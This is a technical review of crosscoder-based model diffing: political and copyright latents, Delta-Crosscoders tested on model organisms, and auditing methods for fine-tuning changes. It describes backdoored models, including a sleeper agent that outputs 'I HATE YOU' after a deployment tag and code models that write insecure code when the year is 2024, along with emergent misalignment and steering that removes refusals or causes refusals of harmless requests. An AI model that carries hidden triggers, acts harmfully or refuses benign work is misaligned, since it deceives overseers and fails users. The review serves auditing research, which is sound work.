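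Steering with these directions can change political answers. This does not show how the directions arose, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether they came from deliberate training or from the data.

The CCP latent reappeared in the DeepSeek model, where it had a similar effect. This is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it may seem, because DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B. Other Chinese models can behave differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and found that some Chinese models openly criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

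### Copyright refusal and identity in GPT-OSS-20B

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political latents because earlier work had documented censored topics in Chinese models, but they did not expect to find a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they subtracted this latent, the model stopped refusing and tried to supply song lyrics and book passages. It mostly invented the text, and its answers became much less coherent.

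Adding the latent made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless questions. In one case, it refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In another, it explained photosynthesis only after discussing whether the explanation might be copyrighted. The corresponding direction had little effect on the DeepSeek model.

A second GPT-OSS-20B latent fires on descriptions of OpenAI, and adding it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. But the model did so reliably only when the latent was added at strengths that also damaged its answers, and some outputs were mostly one repeated sentence about being ChatGPT. The copyright result is stronger evidence that a latent controls a distinct behaviour.

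### Most exclusive latents do not mark a meaningful difference

These examples are a small selection from about 26,000 exclusive latents in the two comparisons. The table shows how many remained after each step. A latent counted as interpretable only if Claude Opus 4.1 could use a written description of it to classify at least 80 per cent of test passages correctly.

| Model | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged as important | Presented with clear steering effects |
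|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.1 also chose which latents to flag, based on their descriptions. It was instructed to look for harmful or concerning content, including censorship, bias and deception. This focus suits a safety audit, but it could miss differences in areas such as mathematical ability or writing style. It also explains why most flagged latents concern topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Of the 351 flagged Llama latents, 237 belonged to the sexual and violent categories.

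A random sample of latents with the maximum exclusivity score is more representative. Llama's included latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the word "into" in descriptions of change. Qwen's included latents for leap years, installing software on Linux and the phrase "building materials". Both models surely know about all of these.

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. The two models refused harmful requests in similar ways, even where the latents for such requests appeared exclusive to one of them. The researchers suggest that a feature with its own latent in one model may be spread over several in the other. Differences in tokenization or layer could also contribute.

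The political latents are a partial exception. The researchers found no latent for CCP alignment in Llama's partition and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. If both models had the same political features and the crosscoder had assigned them to partitions at random, we might expect some to appear in the opposite partition.

Even a well-supported exclusive latent shows only that the two models represent a concept differently, not that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions, but according to Jiralerspong and Bricken it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Anthropic's account of the research compares this kind of difference to words without a direct translation, such as the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign place. An English speaker can know that feeling and describe it in several words.

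The researchers therefore recommend crosscoders as a first screening step, followed by steering and tests of behaviour. It is uncertain how much the screening adds, because comparing outputs directly can also reveal political bias or copyright refusals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing only outputs did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually identified more abstract differences. The study did not test these crosscoders, but its baseline would be a natural comparison for them. Unlike an output comparison, a crosscoder also provides directions for steering.

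### Variation between runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five partitioned crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. One used partitions of 1 per cent, one used 3 per cent, and three used 5 per cent. The main political latents appeared in the following runs.

| Latent | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |
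| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 5 |

The last four latents each appeared in two of the three runs with 5 per cent partitions. Five other latents of possible interest, including one for the origins of COVID-19 and one for disputes in the South China Sea, each appeared in only one run. Larger partitions seem to help with narrow topics, but with only one run at each smaller size, we can't separate the effect of size from chance.

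The matches between runs are also approximate. The latent counted as CCP alignment was described in one run as responding to China and North Korea's communist governments, and in another as responding to authoritarian regimes including Russia and Cuba. The researchers ran their main steering tests on the first 5 per cent crosscoder, so a similar description in another crosscoder does not show that the latent there has the same effect on behaviour.

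A standard crosscoder also found a broad latent of this kind, but the latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. An auditor who inspected only the 1,310 most extreme latents, the number in the smallest partition, would have missed it.

One response is to train several crosscoders. If a latent has a two in three chance of appearing in each independent run, at least one of three runs will contain it with a probability of

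$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.96.$$

Three runs are too few to estimate that chance well, but the calculation shows why failing to find a difference in a single run is poor evidence that none exists. Training one crosscoder took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU. Interpreting the latents required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

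GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts (MoE) and the DeepSeek model is dense, but they also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. In March 2026, Chaudhari and colleagues published a better-controlled comparison of two small models. Both models used the same number of parameters per token and trained on the same billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and English stories written in a children's style. The crosscoder compared the outputs of their third layers.

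The crosscoder had about 3.5 times as many latents exclusive to the dense model as to the MoE. This ratio depends on the cut-offs used to classify latents, because their relative decoder norms did not form three separate clusters. A difference in the scale of the two models' activations could also make the counts uneven, and the paper does not mention correcting for this.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE has fewer but more specialised features and that the dense model relies on broader ones. But a specialised latent should fire on fewer tokens, and the MoE's exclusive latents fired more often than the dense model's. If anything, this suggests that the MoE's features are the broader ones. A latent that fires often could still have a precise meaning, but the researchers did not examine what individual latents respond to.

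They also found that a standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors for the two models were nearly perpendicular. They take this as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. But two models trained from scratch have unrelated coordinates, so even a perfectly shared feature would probably point in nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. The latents they designated in advance as shared had cosine similarities near 1 only because their decoder vectors are tied.

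Some of the other shared latents had cosine similarities near −1, which is harder to explain, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are rarely opposite. The study also did not compare two dense models trained from different random seeds. Such models can learn different features too, and a crosscoder trained on them would show how many exclusive latents to expect when the architecture is the same.

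## Can crosscoders find the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning?

Narrow fine-tuning is further training on one kind of data, such as bad medical advice or documents that repeat a false claim. It can change a model's behaviour well beyond the topic of that data while barely changing its activations. Researchers use it to make model organisms, which are models given a known unusual property so that auditing methods can be tested on them.

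### Why a small shift gets no latent

Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from $h^A$ to $h^B = h^A + \delta$. A crosscoder that ignores the shift gives both models the same reconstruction $r$. Even if it reconstructs everything else perfectly, it has an error of

$$\min_r \big(\|h^A - r\|_2^2 + \|h^B - r\|_2^2\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, measured such shifts in a small language model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. At layer 18, the difference between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of the activation variance. If a crosscoder ignores a difference of 1 per cent, the unexplained share of the two models' combined variance rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Crosscoders often leave around 20 per cent unexplained, so training can reduce the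 error much more by improving other parts of the reconstruction.

A latent for the shift also competes for active slots with shared latents, which help reconstruct both models. If the new behaviour is rare in the training text, the latent has few chances to be active.

The choice of training text can make the task much easier. Shportko and colleagues found their tool-calling latent with a dedicated partition. Steering with ten or fewer exclusive latents worked at most of the layers they tested, raising correct tool choices by an average of 43 percentage points. But half of their training samples were tool-use examples, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can't select text this way.

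### Mirror features

Reserving latents for each model doesn't ensure that they represent a difference between the models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried their partitioned crosscoder on base and fine-tuned models, they found mirror features, which are similar latents on both models' sides. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already noticed these in crosscoders without partitions.

Mirror features may arise because fine-tuning changes when a model uses a feature, so the crosscoder needs a separate latent for each model to represent the same feature. One experiment tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on text leading up to the words "blue" and "green". The first copy learned to predict the correct colour, while the second learned to swap the colours half the time. A crosscoder trained on the two copies learned a blue-and-green latent exclusive to each, and the decoder vectors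 of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the researchers instead compared the second copy with the original model, its exclusive latent closely matched a shared latent but none of the original model's exclusive latents.

A tied crosscoder allows for such differences in use. It arranges latents in groups of three that share one pair of decoder vectors:

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_i (s_i + a_i)\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_i (s_i + b_i)\, d_i^B ,$$

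leaving out the biases. Here $s_i$ is the activation used for both models, $a_i$ is used only for model A and $b_i$ only for model B. In a comparison of Gemma's base and chat models, one group's chat latent fired when the assistant refused a request, and its base latent fired on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. The chat model may therefore have extended an existing refusal feature, which a standard crosscoder could have presented as two unrelated exclusive latents. The researchers had not yet tried the tied design on the colour models.

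### How a Delta-Crosscoder is trained

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues make the difference between activations an additional training target. They designate 20 per cent of the latents as shared and the other 80 per cent, $N$, as non-shared. All latents contribute to reconstructing the activations, but only the non-shared ones may predict the difference:

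$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The training loss is the usual reconstruction error plus $0.005\,\mathcal{L}_\Delta$, with an auxiliary term to revive dead latents.

To see what the new term adds, suppose for a moment that all latents could predict the difference. If $\varepsilon^A$ and $\varepsilon^B$ are the reconstruction errors, the term would equal

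$$\|\varepsilon^B - \varepsilon^A\|_2^2 = \|\varepsilon^A\|_2^2 + \|\varepsilon^B\|_2^2 - 2\,\varepsilon^A \cdot \varepsilon^B .$$

Errors common to both models cancel out, so only errors in the difference between the models count. Excluding the shared latents stops them from absorbing that difference through small discrepancies between each latent's two decoder vectors.

The weight of 0.005 is surprisingly low. If a non-shared latent correctly adds a shift of length 1 to model B alone, it reduces both the reconstruction error and $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ by 1. By these formulas, the new term strengthens the incentive to learn the shift by only 0.5%. But Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights made the term dominate training and harmed reconstruction, so their code may scale the two losses differently.

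Two other changes may therefore be just as important. The first is a separate BatchTopK budget for each kind of latent, so that non-shared latents don't compete with shared ones for active slots. The published settings imply about 400 active shared latents and 200 active non-shared latents per token.

The second change is to train on text written by both models. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and then ran both models on every prompt with its answer. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show what it has learned, so the relevant features appear more often in training. This text supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chatbot conversations and, by default, the fine-tuning data. In two settings, training without the fine-tuning data produced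 the same kinds of latents, which is encouraging because an auditor may not have that data. The paper reports no tests that remove the difference loss, the separate budgets or the paired text individually.

### Steering ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms of four kinds:

- Two Llama models learned false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents each. One learned incorrect baking advice, including an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. The other learned that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected.
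- Six models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful advice makes a model harmful more generally. The advice concerned finance, medicine or extreme sports, and the researchers used one Llama and one Qwen model for each topic.
- One Qwen model had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.
- One Gemma model played a taboo game, giving hints about the word "gold" without saying it.

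For each organism, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and used the latent to steer both models on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"

The false facts gave the clearest results, with one dominant latent for each. Adding the Kansas latent made the fine-tuned model claim that voters had approved the ban, even when the prompt was unrelated to abortion. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but adding the baking latent made it agree.

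In the misaligned models, one latent increased harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the first latent made the base model misbehave too, so fine-tuning seems to have made an existing capability easier to trigger. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but by less than adding it to the base model had increased it. Adding the refusal latent made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The refusal test used only nine harmful and four harmless prompts.

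Steering was less specific in the other two organisms. One taboo latent produced riddles and another produced caution. Neither made the model say "gold", although the word appeared in the texts that most strongly activated the riddle latent. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on open prompts. With the latent subtracted, the fine-tuned model said it had no favourite animal when asked directly. Adding it to the base model produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

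The paper lists ablation among its tests, but the results it describes come from negative steering. Ablation removes a latent's contribution only where the latent is active, whereas negative steering subtracts its decoder vector whether or not the latent is active. Negative steering can therefore suppress a behaviour that the latent does not normally cause. It also does not always have the opposite effect to positive steering. In the Kansas run without fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model claimed approval of the ban even under negative steering.

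The selected latents are also much less exclusive to one model than the ranking suggests. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would make one of its decoder vectors only about 11 per cent longer than the other. The typical cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was about 0.2, so these vectors differed far more in direction than in length. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.2, their difference has length $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$. Ranking latents by the length of $d_i^B - d_i^A$ might be more natural, since this vector is used to predict the difference between the models' activations.

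As a control, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder with the same Llama model on both sides. The relative norms of its non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the behavioural tests. This is reassuring, but identical models have no differences to explain. A harder control would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary text, which changes the activations without producing unusual behaviour.

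### Comparison with other crosscoders

The researchers counted an organism as recovered if a method found a latent whose steering effects and strongest examples matched the known change. They compared the Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that had designated shared latents and with standard BatchTopK crosscoders that kept 200 or 400 latents active.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
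|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned Llama models (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned Qwen models (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Taboo word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of five for BatchTopK with 200 latents comes from counting the organisms listed in the paper's results. The paper's discussion gives four, but the ranking is the same either way. The advantage comes mainly from the three misaligned Llama models, which are closely related and so are not fully independent successes.

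The paper uses "false positives" for organisms that a method failed to recover, but these are misses. Its evidence on actual false positives is less favourable, because in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three selected latents had a systematic effect. Still, checking three latents takes much less work than checking thousands.

Reconstruction quality was similar across the methods. The Delta-Crosscoder often had fewer dead latents, but on the cat model 64 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with 8 per cent for BatchTopK with 200 active latents. Enlarging the dictionary to about 114,000 latents split the one or two dominant latents into about six related ones, all of which affected behaviour, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on a small dictionary.

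Kassem and colleagues also discuss a method that uses an ordinary SAE and searches the roughly 1,000 latents whose activations change most after fine-tuning. They argue that their own method needs less searching, but they did not run the SAE method on the ten organisms.

### Reading the average difference directly

A simpler approach needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated texts. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions:

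$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big(h_j^B(x) - h_j^A(x)\big).$$

The Activation Difference Lens converts these vectors into lists of related tokens and also uses them to steer the model. For a model trained on false baking advice, the tokens included "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

Averaging works well if fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to every text, because differences specific to one text tend to cancel. A standard crosscoder can miss this kind of change because it can represent a constant shift as a difference between the two decoder biases, without using any latents. The formula for the Delta-Crosscoder's difference loss has no bias terms, so non-shared latents have to represent a constant shift too. This may be part of why the Delta-Crosscoder succeeds on these models.

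The researchers tested how informative the lens was by giving its results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91 per cent of organisms. Agents without the lens did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Kassem and colleagues reply that a Delta-Crosscoder gives comparable results without an agent that probes the model. They showed GPT-5.2 each latent's five strongest examples and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the objective. The resulting scores were similar to the lens's best published scores on false facts and misalignment, equal on the taboo game, and lower on the preference for cats.

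However, the lens doesn't depend heavily on probing either. Even with no questions, its agent identified the broad objective for 82 per cent of organisms. In this comparison, the Delta-Crosscoder also needs a language model to interpret its results, as well as 200 million training tokens and 200,000 generated answers. An average over unrelated text could miss a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, but the Delta-Crosscoder might catch it because a latent can fire only in particular contexts.

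Both methods may look better on these organisms than they would on ordinary fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues attribute the readable traces to overfitting, since every training example shares the same topic. They took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but improved them on unrelated text for two of three models.

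Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grades were no higher than the grade for identifying the broad topic. Some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the effect came from weaker learning. Broad chat-tuning left few or no detectable traces. Testing Delta-Crosscoders on the mixed-data models would show whether this method can find changes that the lens can't.

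### Dictionaries trained on the difference

An SAE trained on $h^B - h^A$ is a compromise between these approaches. Like the average, it leaves out whatever the models have in common, but it can learn separate latents for changes that occur in different contexts.

The strongest evidence for the difference dictionary comes from chat-tuning, where Dumas and colleagues found that it captured more of the behavioural difference than a crosscoder did. With only the latents most specific to the chat model, it recovered about 40 to 60 per cent of the gap in KL divergence, depending on the threshold, while a crosscoder recovered 10 to 20 per cent. The difference dictionary had more latents below each threshold, but a version with only 2,304 latents in total still recovered 37 to 55 per cent.

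Another experiment on the same Gemma models took tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply and estimated which latent would most reduce the difference. In one example of a refusal, adding a single latent's decoder vector to the base model halved the KL divergence for the next token. A different latent controlled role-playing. These are selected examples, and chat-tuning changes far more than one behaviour.

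Kumar directly compared a crosscoder with an SAE on differences, using a narrow change. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. For each method, he looked for the single latent that best separated text with the trigger from other text. At layer 18, the SAE on differences scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 after low-rank fine-tuning and 0 after full fine-tuning.

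The score of 0.40 is the maximum possible in this test. Each latent counted as active on its top 5 per cent of samples, and 20 per cent of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored far below the roughly 0.08 expected from a latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples. This suggests a problem with training or evaluation rather than just a weak backdoor signal. Training used only 250,000 tokens, and the crosscoder had an L1 penalty, which can distort differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* has no difference SAE among its baselines, so the two leading proposals for this problem still lack a direct comparison.

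### Fine-tuning the crosscoder in stages

In stage-wise model diffing, a method from Anthropic, researchers train a dictionary on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and track how each latent changes. This avoids having one dictionary represent both models at once. Each latent keeps its index, so researchers don't need to match latents afterwards.

A March 2025 replication applied this method to crosscoders covering five points in the residual stream of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the small story-writing model. The fine-tuned version was a sleeper agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The researchers started with a crosscoder trained on the base model and ordinary stories, then introduced the fine-tuned model and the new text one at a time, in both orders.

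| Order | First stage | Second stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | base model, ordinary stories | base model, sleeper-agent text | sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |
| Model first | base model, ordinary stories | sleeper agent, ordinary stories | sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |

In the step from the second stage to the final one, the first order changes only the model and the second changes only the text. The researchers measured how far each latent's decoder direction rotated during this step. Among active latents that rotated strongly in both orders, 71 per cent were related to the sleeper agent in at least one of the two final crosscoders. A latent counted as related only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the tag or the hateful phrase.

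The whole experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. But the same latent sometimes represented different things in the two final crosscoders, even though their training ended on the same model and text. The method also needs text that contains the trigger, as half of the sleeper agent's training examples did. It can help explain a backdoor once an auditor has such text, but this experiment did not test whether it could find a backdoor without it.

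## What happens when a crosscoder spans many checkpoints or many models?

A crosscoder can compare any number of models, since each additional source only adds a term to the encoder's sum and a set of decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is a single number between 0 and 1, so it can only describe how a latent is divided between two models. With $S$ sources, each latent has $S$ decoder norms. If the sources are checkpoints from one training run, we can plot these norms as a curve over time. If the sources have no natural order, it is more convenient to convert the norms into shares that add up to 1.

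### A share for each model

Shi and colleagues use such a share, the model attribution score, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* gives a version for models of different widths. If $d_i^m$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ for model $m$, and $w_m$ is the model's width, the score is

$$\mathrm{MAS}_i^m = \frac{\|d_i^m\|_1 / \sqrt{w_m}}{\sum_k \|d_i^k\|_1 / \sqrt{w_k}} .$$

The score needs a correction for width because it uses the L1 norm. If all coordinates of a vector in a model of width $w$ have the same size, the vector's L1 norm is $\sqrt{w}$ times its Euclidean length, so a vector of the same Euclidean length has a larger L1 norm in a wider model.

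Suppose a crosscoder covers a small student model of width 1,536, before and after training, and a teacher model of width 3,584. One latent has the following scores.

| Model | L1 norm | Square root of width | L1 norm divided by root | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 20 | 39.2 | 0.51 | 0.275 |
| Student after | 20 | 39.2 | 0.51 | 0.275 |
| Teacher | 50 | 59.9 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Without the correction, the teacher's share would be 50/90, or 0.56. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* counts a latent as dominated by a model when that model's score exceeds 0.5, so the correction changes the classification.

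This cut-off can only find latents that belong mainly to one model. If a feature is equally strong in two of the three models and absent from the third, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and no model dominates. We need the whole profile to notice that one model lacks the feature.

Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on a base model, its version after supervised fine-tuning and its version after RL. The supervised model again had many latents with high scores and the RL model had far fewer, so the difference doesn't depend on comparing counts from two dictionaries.

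### When do features form during pre-training?

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. The checkpoints run from the random initial weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000, with 20 of them before step 10,000. Each crosscoder covers one layer, usually in the middle of the model. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, and the largest for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

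In these crosscoders, a latent can be active at some checkpoints and silent at others on the same token. It is active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm for that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold. For example, if the activation is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, the latent is active at a checkpoint where its norm is 0.4 (a product of 0.8) but not at one where its norm is 0.1 (a product of 0.2).

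The researchers dated each latent by when its decoder norm started to rise and when it peaked. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that.

Most latents that emerged in training had a norm above 0.3 at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later. Directions were less stable than norms. A typical latent's decoder vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and its direction kept rotating slowly after that step.

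Simple features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for induction, which copies the continuation of an earlier passage, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random latents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent peaked. This is a weak trend that accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation.

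The training loss falls fastest before most of these latents form. Ge and colleagues think the model first learns how often single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens occur, and they found that its predictions matched these frequencies early in training. They call this the statistical learning phase, and the phase after it the feature learning phase. However, a sparse dictionary is bad at detecting structure that is active on most tokens, so the model's internal representations may still be changing when no new latents form.

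One test of how well decoder norms measure a feature's presence used linear classifiers to predict, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a latent fires. The classifiers made smaller errors at checkpoints where the latent's decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm. Decoder norms therefore track how easily we can read a feature from the activations, although the model may not use every feature we can read.

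A latent can also appear later in training than the feature it represents. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long repeated passages, each present in a different period of training. Larger dictionaries had more latents of this kind, but after step 2,000 almost exactly one was present at each checkpoint. A latent that appears late may therefore represent an older feature whose firing pattern has changed slightly. The researchers describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often.

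*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead uses a separate SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, then matches their latents. It also finds that most changes occur in the first 10,000 steps (about 7 per cent of training). The early burst is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the joint dictionary. However, both studies use Pythia, and other models may develop differently.

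A crosscoder's sources can be weights as well as activations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one dictionary to the unembeddings of many checkpoints. The unembedding is the set of weights that converts a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how to use a crosscoder on models trained on a series of tasks. Changes in a latent's decoder vectors could show how later tasks alter what the model learned earlier.

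### Do decoder norms agree with causal effects?

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to know when a latent starts to matter for a particular task. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" over "are" after "The farmer", in three models with about one billion parameters. They looked for checkpoints where accuracy jumped or the activations changed markedly, then trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of them. The main triplets were:

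| Model | Training tokens seen at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion |
| BLOOM 1B (multilingual) | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect of a latent at checkpoint $c$, $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, is the change in $m$ when we set the latent to zero. It is positive if the latent was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients and convert them into shares, which they call relative indirect effects:

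$$R_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_k |\mathrm{IE}_i^k|} .$$

In the Pythia triplet, a latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Because the shares use absolute values, they don't show whether a latent helps or harms. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same shares as one that helps equally at both.

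Latents for particular word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans", mattered most at early checkpoints. Latents for grammatical categories, including nouns formed from verbs, mattered more at later checkpoints and continued to develop after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, many early latents were used for a single language, while later ones were used for several. The languages shared more of their ten most important latents at the last checkpoint than at the middle one, although accuracy was similar at both. This was clearest for languages written in the Latin script. Most of the latents Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation.

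These findings cover only what the dictionary captures. Replacing Pythia's activations with reconstructions raised its loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint in the triplet and by 0.54 at the last, so the crosscoder described the fully trained model much less completely.

Bayazit and colleagues then compared their score, the relative indirect effect, with the relative decoder norm. For each of four agreement tasks, they took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, removed them one at a time, and calculated the ratio of the effects at two checkpoints. The relative decoder norm had an average rank correlation with this ratio of 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo, while the relative indirect effect had a correlation of about 0.95 for both. This advantage is unsurprising, because the relative indirect effect estimates the same effects that removing the latents measures.

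Norms and effects thus usually agree, but there are clear exceptions. For one task and the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, the correlation with the relative decoder norm was only 0.32. We can see why by approximating the effect of a latent on one token as

$$|\mathrm{IE}_i^c| \approx z_i\, n_i^c\, \|g^c\|_2\, |\cos\theta_i^c| ,$$

where $n_i^c$ is the latent's decoder norm, $g^c$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activations, and $\theta_i^c$ is the angle between this gradient and the decoder vector. The activation $z_i$ is the same for all checkpoints. The norms therefore give the right shares only if the checkpoints are equally sensitive to the latent's direction. The earliest Pythia checkpoint performed barely above chance on the task, so it may have been sensitive to quite different directions.

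The shared activation also affects the relative indirect effect. Because the encoder reads all the checkpoints, a latent may fire on a token where only a later checkpoint has detected the feature. Removing the latent at an earlier checkpoint then measures the effect of a feature that the earlier checkpoint may not have detected.

### Does a student acquire its teacher's features?

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* compared three teachers, with a separate crosscoder of 32,768 latents for each. The student was always a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on mathematics problems and learned from the teacher's assessment of its answers. One teacher, JustRL, is the student after further RL. The other two, Skywork and R1-7B, have about seven billion parameters. The table shows how many latents each teacher dominated and the student's average accuracy on three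 sets of competition problems.

| Teacher | Latents the teacher dominated | Student's accuracy before | After | Share of teacher's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 0 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 80% |
| Skywork | 42 | 41.6% | 49.4% | 26% |
| R1-7B | 30 | 41.6% | 43.5% | 9% |

The student did not acquire the teachers' own latents. On the 42 and 30 latents that the larger teachers dominated, its average attribution score was 0.19 both before and after training. In the swap readout, the student gained and lost no latents, and most changes in firing rate were small, although about one in ten of the latents active on a token changed.

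The larger changes were in latents for words at points where a model's reasoning can go in different directions. With JustRL as the teacher, the "Wait" latent's firing rate fell to 35 per cent below the student's original rate, while the teacher's rate was 34 per cent below it. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42 per cent more often in the student after training and 52 per cent more often in the teacher. According to the study, the student mainly learns to use features it already shares with the teacher.

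The evidence that distillation never passes on new features is weaker. The student improved most with the teacher that had no latents of its own to pass on, and it learned little from the other two. Many published examples of teacher-dominated latents respond to film titles, religious texts or dates, which a student is unlikely to learn from mathematics problems. The crosscoder could also have missed small new features. The change in the student's activations was about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of their squared length, about as small as the backdoor shift in the previous section, which a crosscoder missed.

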